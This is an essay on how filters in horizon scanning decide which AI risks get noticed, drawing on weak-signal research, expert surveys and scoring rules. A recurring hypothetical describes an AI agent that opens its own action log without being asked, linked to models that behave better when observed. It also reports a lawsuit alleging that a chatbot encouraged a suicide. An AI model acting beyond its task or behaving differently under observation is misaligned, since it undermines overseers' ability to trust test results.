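# How significance filters in horizon scanning decide which AI risks get noticed

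## What horizon scanning is and why it must filter

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Governments, companies and international bodies use it to get some warning of new technologies and new dangers, and many of them now point it at artificial intelligence. They turn up far more signs than anyone can follow. So a person, a rule or a piece of software has to decide which signs go forward as important and which go no further, and whatever does that job is a significance filter. (Statisticians use "significance filter" for something else, the publication of only those results that reach statistical significance.)

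On 11 June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US court, alleging that the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged her daughter to kill herself. The Straits Times reported the lawsuit online before dawn the next day, Singapore time, in *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026).

The other harm is hypothetical. A lender uses an AI system to score loan applicants out of 100, and in one year the system scores 40,000 people from certain districts two points too low. Most of them get the same decision they would have got with the correct score, but 800 fall just below the cut-off because of the error and receive an ordinary refusal letter. Nobody knows that anything went wrong, probably not even the lender.

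Someone monitoring AI harms would almost certainly notice the lawsuit, because it has a date, a plaintiff and a well-known defendant. The scoring error would come to light only if somebody with access to the scores thought to compare districts. Visibility here has very little to do with the size of the harm. If the lender were ten times bigger, the error would do ten times the harm but be no easier to see. This doesn't mean that the loans deserve more attention than the lawsuit, since a death is far worse than a refused loan, though the suit's claims are still allegations.

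### Scanning, forecasting and incident monitoring

The European Commission has defined horizon scanning as "the systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments". *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) reproduces the full definition, which is very broad and covers trends, persistent problems, threats and matters at the margins of current thinking. The definition also mentions criteria for searching and filtering, so filtering is part of scanning from the start.

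Scanners most prize weak signals, which are early, incomplete and ambiguous signs of a possible change. According to *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, they begin as background noise but may prove to be part of a pattern once someone connects them with other information. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 3*, a training manual from the Canadian government's foresight unit, describes them as perhaps one or two incidents or data points. It warns that people who hear of them often discount them because they don't fit an existing plan or picture of the world.

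Forecasting, unlike horizon scanning, puts a probability on a stated outcome, for example a 30 per cent chance that a US court will hold an AI developer liable for a user's death before 2029. In 2029 anyone can check whether it happened. But somebody has to think of an outcome before anyone can forecast it, and scanning is largely a search for outcomes that nobody has thought to ask about. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), also from the Government Office for Science, adds that forecasting models mostly project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, and that they become less reliable as the world changes. The two activities still overlap. The method in the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* starts with horizon scanning and lists crowd forecasts among the material to scan.

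Incident monitoring records what has already happened. It helps with scanning because a run of similar records may be the first sign of something larger. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted events reported in the news into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracked whether each theme's share of the coverage was growing, coming and going, or declining. A scanner can take a growing theme as a prompt to look closer, though a theme's share can grow simply because reporters lost interest in another.

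Incident records are also less useful for finding harms that nobody has named yet. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) offer a method for using patchy public data to judge whether a given harm is getting worse. The analyst has to specify what to count beforehand, and Mengesha and colleagues concede that the method won't identify new mechanisms of harm.

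### The basic terms

The examples below all come from an imaginary hospital, where an AI system decides which emergency patients doctors see first.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which an AI system leads to harm | The system ranks a stroke patient as low priority, and the patient dies waiting |
| Hazard | An event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident | An update makes the system underrate strokes in young people, but no such patient has come in yet |
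| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A nurse spots a wrong ranking and fetches a doctor in time |
| Salience | How strongly an event draws attention, whatever its real importance | The death leads the local news; an extra four minutes' wait for ten thousand patients does not |
| Threshold | The level of severity or evidence above which someone flags a sign or must report an event | The hospital tells its regulator only about errors that kill or seriously injure |
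| Exposure | How much opportunity for harm there was | The system ranked 60,000 patients last year |
| Selection effect | A distortion that arises because some events are more likely than others to enter the record | Errors come to light more often when the patient has persistent relatives |

"Incident" and "hazard" are used here as defined by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, instead treats "nearly causing" harm as an incident, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). The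 nurse's quick catch is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident in the database, and anyone comparing totals from the two has to allow for this difference.

The lender's scoring error fits the OECD's definition if it amounts to unlawful discrimination. Perset and Aranda chose the wording "event, circumstance or series of events" with small incidents in mind that add up to a serious one. Even so, the error stays out of the record because nobody reports it.

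### Who watches for AI risks

Many people scan for new technology. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, some by government units and some by international initiatives. The people who scan for AI developments fall into half a dozen groups with very different views of the field.

Government foresight units look furthest ahead. In June 2026, the foresight unit at the UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, written with the AI Security Institute and the government's technology department. It describes five scenarios for AI in 2030 that officials can test their policies against, and deliberately doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

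The OECD runs a monitor that picks AI incidents and hazards out of the world's news. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database also rely heavily on journalists, which affects the research that uses them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Both studies list these problems as limitations. They are reasonable inferences from how the data are collected, but neither study measured how much is missing.

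AI safety institutes test AI systems directly. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems, including their abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers monitor their own products, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of what they find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that these disclosures are hard to use as a measure of danger, because the totals depend on how much a company spends on detection and mix harms that may have occurred with harms the company prevented. Expert panels review the published research. The best known produces the International AI Safety Report, which is supported by more than 30 nations. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* identifies deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks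 as the main concerns of the 2026 edition.

A safety institute can find a dangerous ability before it harms anyone, whereas a record of past harms can include it only afterward. A developer can examine conversations that newspapers will never report. But none of these groups is well placed to find the lender's missing two points. Finding them would probably take an auditor, a regulator with the power to demand data, or a stubborn researcher.

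### Why nobody can follow everything

The OECD's monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, about 1,000 events a day relate to AI, and the monitor records around ten of them as incidents or hazards, though the paper elsewhere gives the daily average as 30. On either figure, the monitor leaves out at least 97 per cent of AI-related events. Most of that is presumably no loss, since events such as product launches aren't harms. But reviewing one day's events for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, a full day's work for about 21 people.

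The OECD has language models do this sorting, but even software that could read everything would not make filtering unnecessary. People must still investigate a sign, argue about it and decide what to do, and a minister with time for three new problems this month can't take up more, however many the software finds. Cuhls makes the related point that the findings of automated scanning stay vague, and that decision-makers can't use them until people have turned them into something to act on.

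Scanning by hand filters just as heavily. The *Futures Toolkit* recommends that ten people each write one short article a week about something they have noticed. After six weeks the team has 60 articles, and its final report covers perhaps four to eight drivers of change. The team groups articles by theme, so some are combined rather than dropped. But each author has also passed over everything else they read that week, and this earlier cut is probably much larger and usually goes unrecorded.

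Scenarios of the future also need to be filtered. In 2023, the Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

A team that refused to filter would still end up filtering by what arrived first or who complained loudest. Igor Ansoff, the management theorist behind the idea of weak signals, described unofficial filters like these inside companies. A team that lowers its threshold for flagging signs will have fewer misses, where a real danger goes unflagged. But unless it also gets better at telling signs apart, it will chase more false alarms, where there is no real danger behind the flag, leaving less time for real dangers.

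### Three questions about a filter

Complaints about filters tend to run together three questions:

1. Does the filter drop signs?
2. Does it drop some kinds of sign more than others?
3. Do people make worse decisions because of it?

Suppose that AI systems cause 200 harms in a year, of which 100 are sudden and 100 are diffuse, meaning that they are spread over many people or a long time with no single event to report. An even filter passes ten of each kind, while a lopsided filter passes 18 sudden harms and two diffuse ones. Both filters pass 20 harms and drop 180, so they differ only in which kinds of harm they pass.

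In the lopsided record, 90 per cent of harms are sudden, when the true share is half. This is bias in the statistical sense, an error in one direction that doesn't go away as more records come in. Only the question about kinds of sign concerns bias, because dropping nine in ten harms evenly leaves a small but unbiased sample.

Whether the bias does damage depends on how people use the record. A minister who divided a budget in proportion to the record would give nine-tenths of the money to sudden harms, a serious mistake if the two kinds matter equally. An emergency team that can help only with sudden harms would prefer the biased filter, which gives it 18 useful leads instead of ten. An analyst who knew that the filter passes 18 per cent of sudden harms and 2 per cent of diffuse ones could work out that there were a hundred of each, although the estimate would be shaky with only two diffuse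 cases recorded.

In practice hardly anyone knows the pass rates, so an analyst can at best put bounds on the truth. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that these bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

Mengesha and colleagues write that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events, which is a claim about the kinds of sign the databases record. Showing that governments are therefore worrying about the wrong risks would also require an argument about who uses the databases and for what. A filter that treated all kinds of sign equally could still miss a serious risk. If it kept one in ten signs of every kind, and one of a hundred diffuse harms were the start of a catastrophe, it would have a 90% chance of dropping that one.

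## Weak signals and the filters inside organisations

Most of the companies surprised by the oil crisis of the 1970s already had modern forecasting and planning systems. Ansoff (1975) pointed out in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* that this undercut the usual explanation for earlier corporate surprises, that the companies had no such systems.

Ansoff thought that companies needed to act on much poorer information than ordinary planning requires. *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021) describes five levels through which knowledge of a coming change builds up. It starts as a conviction that something is going to happen. Later somebody works out where the change is coming from, and then what it will do, how serious it will be and when it will arrive. Ordinary planning needs the later levels, because nobody can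 budget for a hunch, but by then there may be little time to act. Ansoff (1980) proposed separate management systems for weak and strong signals, so that a company could deal with issues as they came up instead of waiting for the next planning round.

### Three filters between a sign and a decision

In later books, Ansoff described three filters that information has to get through, one after another, before anyone acts on it. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) explains them. The surveillance filter is the set of methods an organisation uses to collect information, which determines what it looks at. The mentality filter is people's existing beliefs, and information that doesn't fit them tends to go no further. The power filter is what those in charge will accept.

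Suppose an AI company is about to release an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. A junior tester runs it through 600 office tasks. In four of the runs, the agent finishes the job and, before reporting back, opens the log file where the company records the agent's actions. Nobody told it to open the file, and it changes nothing in it.

The company's test software checks only whether the agent finished each task, and staff read only the transcripts of failed runs. This is the surveillance filter. The agent finished its task in all four runs, so they count as passes, and they are noticed only because the tester opened one by mistake, got curious and looked for more. She tells her team leader, who has seen agents open hundreds of irrelevant files and assumes that this is more of the same. That assumption is an example of the mentality filter, though the team leader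 may well be right. A colleague who had worked on models that behave better when observed would probably have reacted differently to the same four transcripts.

If the team leader is uneasy enough to pass the matter up, it reaches the head of product, who has promised customers a release in nine days. A proper investigation would take three weeks. The head of product asks for stronger evidence, nobody has time to collect any, and the release goes ahead. Ansoff's power filter often works through this kind of delay. According to Ilmola and Kuusi, the managers most likely to neglect or hold up news are those whose own importance it would reduce.

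Later writers have not always kept to that meaning. Van Veen and Ortt describe the last filter as the loss of information when people tell each other about a signal, which can happen without self-interest. By the time a report of the four runs reaches the head of product, it may say only "some unusual file access" in a weekly summary.

Nobody in this story hid anything or behaved stupidly. And if the agent's habit is harmless, the filters have saved the company three weeks.

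### How the question and the method shape a scan

Ilmola and Kuusi tried to observe filters in a global energy company that was looking for new ways to grow. In spring 2004 they randomly divided managers and senior experts into four groups. They asked two groups an open question about anything in the business environment that could challenge the company's strategy, and the other two a narrower question about new opportunities for the company. Of the 170 people invited, 130 replied, submitting 342 signals in total.

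The narrower question brought in about 27 per cent fewer signals but made surprisingly little difference to their variety. The three most popular categories accounted for 53 per cent of the signals under the open question and only 3.5 percentage points more under the narrow one. One question also asked about challenges and the other about opportunities, so even the difference in numbers may have had little to do with openness.

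How people used the signals afterwards seems to have mattered more. One group wrote scenarios individually on the web, and their descriptions covered 8.7 issues on average. Another group had a similar task but met in two workshops. Its descriptions covered four issues on average, and all concerned production. The participants had cut the parts that didn't fit, and they took only the four most predictable descriptions forward for further analysis, even though the aim was to find surprises. A third group, with a single workshop, produced one radical idea in six descriptions, whereas 40 per cent of the web group's ideas were radical.

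Ilmola and Kuusi expected discussion to make the arguments both narrower and deeper. The second workshop did produce longer chains of argument, but so did working alone on the web, which they had not predicted. They left out the fourth group because the company needed it for a different task. The study covered only one company, and its three groups differed in several ways, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from meeting face to face and how much from the extra round of selection.

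They also built a web tool to open the filters. People submit signals anonymously, which is meant to weaken the power filter, and each participant then rates the relevance of 30 to 40 random signals. In the energy company, the signals that nearly everyone rated as highly relevant together described the existing strategy. The tool therefore also picks out signals with low average relevance ratings and strong disagreement among participants.

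Suppose ten engineers rate the tester's report from 0 to 10. Eight give it 1 and two give it 9, for an average of 2.6. Everyone gives a complaint about the office printers 2 or 3, which also averages 2.6. A scan that kept only the highest averages would drop both. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the ratings spread, is 3.2 for the tester's report and about 0.5 for the printers, so Ilmola and Kuusi's tool would bring the report back for discussion. The tool only finds things that a minority takes seriously, and someone still has to check whether the minority is right.

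Ilmola-Sheppard and Kuusi turned these ideas into hypotheses in a 2013 follow-up, *Information filters as one of the means of managing strategic fit*. They expected anonymity, open questions and a varied set of participants to widen a scan, and repeated rounds of expert selection to remove controversial information. They had earlier recommended a narrow scan, however, where resources are scarce and the environment is fairly predictable.

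### How top managers perceive emerging change

In *Compensating for perceptual filters in weak signal assessments*, Van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub (2019) of Delft University of Technology interviewed 13 Dutch top managers, each from a company that led its industry. They asked each manager to recall important outside information that had led to a change of direction, and then asked about failures. The interviews yielded 47 signals and 96 interpretations of them.

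The managers recognised the filters. In seven interviews they admitted missing signs of crucial changes, though this counts only the misses they knew about. They also named 63 barriers to interpreting signals and acting on them. Of these, 37 were internal to the company, such as groupthink and colleagues who withheld information.

But they had also found ways around the filters. They consulted a wide range of sources and looked for things that didn't fit their view of the world. They put off judging a signal until they had discussed it with people from different backgrounds. In the AI company, this would mean showing the four transcripts to a security specialist and perhaps a psychologist before deciding that the transcripts didn't matter.

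The study can't show that these habits made the companies successful, because van Veen and colleagues interviewed no managers of mediocre companies, who may have the same habits. The managers they did interview were describing their own good judgement from memory. They also refused to be recorded, so the evidence consists of notes that the managers later approved.

The same interviews led to a useful criticism of earlier research. Van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub (2018) argue in *Mental Models of the Environment Particular to Weak Signal Analysis* that whether a signal is weak depends on the observer. A trend that is familiar to one manager may baffle another, yet researchers had rarely checked that the "weak" signals in their studies seemed weak to the participants.

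In Van Veen's doctoral dissertation, *Straws That Tell the Wind* (2020), twenty top managers each saw 15 descriptions of possible developments, chose the ones they wanted to discuss and talked through what those developments might mean. Van Veen coded 208 of these interpretations for how unfamiliar the development seemed to the manager and how much existing knowledge the manager used to make sense of it.

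Van Veen found that the managers drew on less of their knowledge when a signal seemed weaker. They also spoke more smoothly, with less of the stuttering and "uhm" that went with searching their memories. Her explanation is that they had less knowledge to connect the signal to. If so, managers tend to do the least interpreting when a signal is unfamiliar and most needs it.

The effect was small, however. The correlation between perceived weakness and use of existing knowledge was −0.12, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 none. The 208 interpretations came from only 20 people, so they were far from independent, and a chance pattern could easily seem more reliable than it was. It was also hard to find developments that managers would consider weak signals. The first five managers said that none of the 15 developments was new to them.

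Van Veen found no significant link between how weak the developments seemed and how many of them a manager chose to discuss. On this crude measure, the managers did not avoid unfamiliar developments. The clearest correlation, just under 0.5, was between the number of developments a manager chose and general expertise. Van Veen recorded expertise by age group, so this means older managers tended to choose more developments.

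### What machine learning does to the filters

If the trouble lies in human attention and beliefs, software might help. Venugopal (2025) studied this in a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory*, through a business school's scenario project, a class of executive MBA students and interviews with foresight experts. Venugopal ran academic papers, tweets, websites and news through a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

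The experts found the program's output obvious or already knew it. The students found it more useful, as a starting point, and many of the themes they had found on their own overlapped with the program's. Venugopal concludes that machine learning doesn't seem to improve the detection of weak signals and that the filters remain. The output is a list of words, which people still interpret through their own beliefs.

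The program could even strengthen the power filter. If it turns up a false lead that suits the most senior person in the room, the others may keep quiet because objecting would mean contradicting both that person and the computer. Some experts also saw an opportunity, because a facilitator can invite everyone to criticise a computer's output without worrying about offending the computer.

These are opinions from interviews, mostly about how useful the output seemed, and Venugopal didn't measure how many real changes the software caught. The interviews also date from 2021 to 2023, and word-grouping software is crude compared with the language models of 2026. A current model could read all 600 of the tester's transcripts and list everything unusual in them, which would greatly weaken the surveillance filter. Someone would still have to decide that opening a log file was worth worrying about,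 and the head of product would still have only nine days.

### Would weaker filters give earlier warning?

According to *Weak signals*, an online article on strategic surprise, people often blame such surprises on a failure to pick the signals out of the noise. Together with Ansoff's filters, this gives an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Early signs exist before a major change.
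2. People could tell those signs from noise at the time.
3. Filters inside organisations remove them.
4. Weaker filters would therefore give earlier warning.

The first premise is true of many changes, but surely not of all. Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020), in *Contextualising weak signals*, object to the idea that a signal is an embryo that grows steadily into a trend, because it ignores the context and the observer's position. Van Veen and Ortt note that the oil embargo surprised even experts who had foreseen higher prices. A few governments had agreed on it, and outsiders may have had little to see. Similarly, if an AI agent misbehaves only when thousands of copies interact, 600 separate test runs will not reveal the problem. The argument can still hold if it claims only that early signs often exist.

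The second premise is much weaker. Venugopal complains that researchers who build signal-detecting software usually test it on past events. In one case, a program grouped words from news published before the COVID-19 pandemic under the label "Disease", and its designers considered the group a likely early signal of the pandemic. The words included "outbreak", "respiratory" and "epidemic", but also "anthrax", "mosquito" and "antibiotic". Venugopal notes that someone without hindsight might have read the list as a warning of biological terrorism. It could just as well have been read as a warning of malaria or drug-resistant bacteria, or as ordinary health news.

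There is better evidence that filters remove signals. Workshop participants in the energy company deleted what didn't fit, and the Delft managers remembered discarding signals and later regretting it, such as signs that large technology companies were moving into their market. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones write in *Building Hyper-Awareness* (2023) that most organisations that scan for weak signals dismiss them as anomalies. Most anomalies presumably do mean nothing, though. The Delft managers also said they were right to drop some signals, and none of these studies counted how often filters are right.

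The conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant all three premises. Suppose that testers at the AI company report 1,000 oddities a year, of which five point to a real fault, and that the company can investigate 40 of them properly. A strict filter passes 20 reports, including one of the five. The staff investigate all 20 and find that fault. A looser filter passes 200, including four of the five, but the staff can still investigate only 40. If they choose at random, they will find 0.8 real faults on average, slightly fewer than with the strict filter.

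A quick second look at the reports would change this. Reading 200 short reports for five minutes each takes about 17 hours. If that reading narrowed them to 40 that still included three of the real faults, the company would find three faults instead of one. So the case for weaker filters depends on having a quick way to follow up what they let through. For the four odd runs, the company could have someone search the other 596 transcripts for the log file, which would take an afternoon and wouldn't delay the release.

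### Recognising a signal before the outcome

The second premise has a deeper problem than bad testing, because some definitions make a weak signal impossible to recognise in advance. Ilmola and Kuusi use Michel Godet's definition, a barely perceptible factor of change that "will constitute a strong trend in the future", which nobody can check at the time. If the agent's interest in its log file ends in disaster, it counts as a weak signal that the filters must have removed, but if it comes to nothing, it never was one. Every surprise therefore supports the theory and no false alarm can count against it, so the theory risks being unfalsifiable.

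One option is to define a weak signal by what might happen. Dufva (2019), in *What is a weak signal?*, written for the Finnish foresight organisation Sitra, calls it an indicator of a potentially emerging issue that "may become significant in the future". This definition doesn't require hindsight, but it includes nearly everything, since almost any issue could become significant.

Van Veen and Ortt collected 68 definitions of a weak signal from the research literature, broke them down into 30 keywords, sorted the definitions statistically into six clusters, and built a single definition from those clusters. They define a weak signal as a perception of something strategically important that is "distant to the perceiver's frame of reference", meaning far from what that person already knows and believes. The greater the distance, the weaker the signal. The four transcripts could therefore be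 a strong signal to a specialist in deceptive models and a very weak one to the head of product on the same day, regardless of what happens later.

This definition makes part of Ansoff's theory testable. A researcher can measure how unfamiliar a piece of information is to someone and then see whether that person is more likely to drop it. Van Veen's experiment was a step towards such a test, and its results were mixed. The managers did less with unfamiliar developments but showed no clear tendency to avoid them.

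The drawback is that the definition doesn't depend on whether the signal is any good. A crank's theory is also very distant from most people's frame of reference. Van Veen and Ortt have probably defended the claim that people neglect what is unfamiliar to them, but the claim that people would get earlier warning if they stopped neglecting it needs separate evidence about outcomes.

Ansoff's defenders could answer that he wasn't trying to predict anything. According to *Preparation Not Prediction* (2026), an article on his legacy, he emphasised an organisation's readiness to detect change and respond to it. A company that rehearses how to withdraw a faulty agent benefits even if the log file turns out to be irrelevant, which makes individual false alarms less embarrassing. But preparation costs money too, and a company that can't prepare for everything still has to choose between signals.

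The claim about earlier warning could be tested without hindsight. An AI company could record every oddity its testers reported, with the date and whether anyone pursued it. A year later, it could investigate a random sample of the dropped reports along with the pursued ones, using people who didn't know which were which. If hardly any of the dropped reports pointed to a real fault, the filters were working. If many did, particularly those that had seemed strangest at the time, Ansoff would have been right about that company. None of the studies here followed dropped signals in this way. Ilmola and Kuusi acknowledge that their study would ideally have gone on to cover the company's strategy and its results.

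## How scanners score signs and where they draw the line

In most organised scans, dozens or even hundreds of people score the same list of signs, the organisers combine the scores, and the items at the top go forward. No single team leader or head of product decides what happens to a sign, but somebody still has to choose what people score, how to combine the scores and how far down the list to go.

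### From a long list to a short one

Conservation scientists have run a horizon scan every year since 2009. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes each step of the latest one. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted about 700 people and submitted 96 issues that might affect wildlife in the next five to ten years. The organisers ruled six out of scope and merged duplicates, leaving 88.

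Each participant then privately gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. People get tired when they score 88 issues in a row, so the organisers sent out the list in three orders. They converted each person's scores to ranks, and 35 issues went on to a workshop. Before the workshop, participants each looked into four or five issues that other people had submitted. At the workshop they debated each issue and scored it again, and the 15 issues with the best median ranks made the final list.

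The United Nations Environment Programme and the International Science Council started a much bigger scan in 2023. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The organisers invited 6,000 people. The 790 who took part came from 132 countries and sent in 1,200 early signs of change. Analysts sorted these into 29 clusters. After workshops that tested the clusters against four scenarios for 2050, they ended up with 280 candidate signals.

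In the second round, 512 of the original participants rated the candidates for likelihood on a seven-point scale and for impact on a three-point scale. A candidate made the shortlist if it ranked in the top quarter for impact and the top half for likelihood, or if five or more people flagged it as a wild card. A panel then chose the final 20, aiming for a balance of subjects and regions.

Each of these cuts can remove something valuable. The first removes whatever the 5,210 people who didn't take part would have said. Sorting entries into clusters removes detail. If somebody had submitted the case of the AI agent that kept opening its own log file, it would probably have gone into a cluster with a name like "AI and human control", and nobody in the second round would have read about the log file.

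Scope rules can exclude large problems because they are someone else's responsibility. The six issues that the conservation scan left out concerned geopolitically driven shifts in funding, although Sutherland and colleagues mention record cuts to science funding as background to the scan.

The likelihood rule is riskier. A danger with a 40 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 has an expected loss of 40, while one with a 2 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10,000 has an expected loss of 200. A rule requiring above-average likelihood would probably drop the second danger, even though it's five times worse on average. A three-point impact scale doesn't help much, since both dangers might get a 3.

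Some scans also filter issues by novelty. The conservation panel treats an issue as too well known if more than 55 per cent of participants have heard of it, and three issues failed that test. The UN scan had no such limit, and its final 20 "weak signals" include antimicrobial resistance, which hardly seems to qualify because the World Health Organization had already named it as one of the ten biggest threats to global health. But a scan of AI risks that applied the 55 per cent rule would exclude deepfake fraud, no matter how bad it was getting, because nearly every expert has heard of it.

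### When only a few people see something

If 12 of the 26 conservation panellists rank an issue first and the other 14 rank it 60th, its median rank is 60 and its mean rank is about 33. An issue that everyone ranks 40th would place above it by median but below it by mean. If only two panellists ranked the first issue first and everyone else ranked it 60th, its mean rank would be over 55, and it would place below the other issue by either measure.

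Medians and ranks stop an enthusiast from pushing a pet issue up the list by giving it 1,000 and everything else 1. But they also give very little weight to strong feelings in a minority, who may be the only participants who understand the subject.

Both scans therefore let participants keep issues that the average scores would have excluded. Conservation panellists could ask to keep an issue that had ranked too low or was too well known, and the panel kept one. In the UN scan, a wild card needed five people, about 1 per cent of those who took part in the second round. These exceptions serve much the same purpose as Ilmola and Kuusi's tool, which looked for signals whose relevance was strongly disputed, but they require somebody to speak up.

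One check on how well this kind of scoring picks issues is *Ten Years On* (2019), in which Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues reviewed the 15 issues from the first conservation scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged. The scan for 2016 included the rise of artificial superintelligence, which has moved quickly since.

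The review that produced the figure of 11 out of 15 covered only issues that had made the list. If the issues that the panel rejected in 2009 did equally well, the scoring added nothing. False alarms are also hard to count, because a warning that people act on may look like one afterwards. According to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), international agreements partly averted unregulated fishing in the central Arctic. The article describes the purpose of scanning as better preparedness rather than accuracy, which is reasonable but makes it even harder to tell a good scan from a bad one.

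### What 272 experts said about AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to rank 24 kinds of AI risk. The list came from an earlier catalogue that sorted 1,725 documented risks, so most of the narrowing happened before the survey began. The survey therefore ranks known kinds of risk and isn't much use for finding new ones.

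The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk in their areas of expertise, they divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. After each round, the experts saw the spread of answers and the reasons people gave, and could change their own answers.

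The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if governments and companies carry on as they are.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
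| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

A gap of 0.05 between first and fifth place is far too small to justify a ranking. Anyone who had room for only three priorities would have to choose them on some other basis.

The number of risks that seem alarming also depends heavily on where scanners draw the line. Eighteen of the 24 had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, only five would stay above 10 per cent, but all 24 would be above 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing answers, not an objective threshold. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

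The experts disagreed most about catastrophe, particularly from misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and centralised power, where there is no past record to go by. The averages don't show this disagreement. If a fifth of the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent and everyone else put it at 4 per cent, the mean would be 21.2 per cent, almost the same as the figure for dangerous capabilities. A panel that all said 21 per cent would have nearly the same mean. A worried minority can therefore lift a risk up a list ranked by the mean, whereas the median in this example would be 4 per cent.

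All the experts also picked up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, only about twice the 12.5 per cent expected if everyone picked three risks at random. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth here but only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be swayed by prominent risks outside their own fields, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture.

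I suspect the scale matters a good deal here.

It's much easier to picture a cyberattack that costs $100 billion than a single day on which overreliance on AI costs that much. One expert on discrimination thought it would be hard to keep the losses from it below $20 billion a year with practical measures. Losses of that size would reach the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe over five years, but not in any single year. The scale also didn't cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the low scores for that risk aren't very informative.

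The probabilities may well all be too high. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, they rated only their own fields, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record do. Saeri and colleagues reply that the answers are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. But if 21.5 per cent were a tenfold overestimate, the correct figure would be about 2 per cent, which would change most people's priorities.

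### What AI agents add to the list

Language models can produce a long list in minutes. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested how good such a list is, using a brainstorming method called the Futures Wheel. The method starts with a technology and traces three rounds of consequences, each following from the one before.

Six AI agents, each given a one-word attitude ranging from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", listed consequences of a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people who want to end their lives with service providers. Each run produced 86 to 110 consequences on average, depending on the product. After benefits and duplicates were removed, 27 to 47 separate risks remained. Human experts working without AI came up with 7 to 17 per product.

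The agents were also better at identifying systemic risks, which could spread widely through society. A group of 170 specialists judged 93 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic. For risks identified by people working without AI, the share was between 12 and 43 per cent in all but one group. However, raters considered the risks identified by people more likely and more severe, but less original. Different specialists rated the two sets, so differences between the raters may explain some of the gap.

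Many of the agents' risks were generic, such as "regulatory fragmentation" or collapsing trust in institutions. Seven senior specialists, whom Fröhling and colleagues call domain leaders, found the lists broad and useful as a starting point. But they set some risks aside because they were vague, applied to any AI system or had no plausible link to the product. They also added 19 risks of their own. One concerned what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. That worry is much more specific than one about social cohesion, and a toy company could act on it right away.

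Fröhling and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model already old when they published, partly because it cost about 75 times less per run than GPT-5. In their trials, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini. The models of late 2026 would surely do better, perhaps on the specific worries too. Still, the study measured readers' opinions of the risks, and nobody yet knows which ones will happen.

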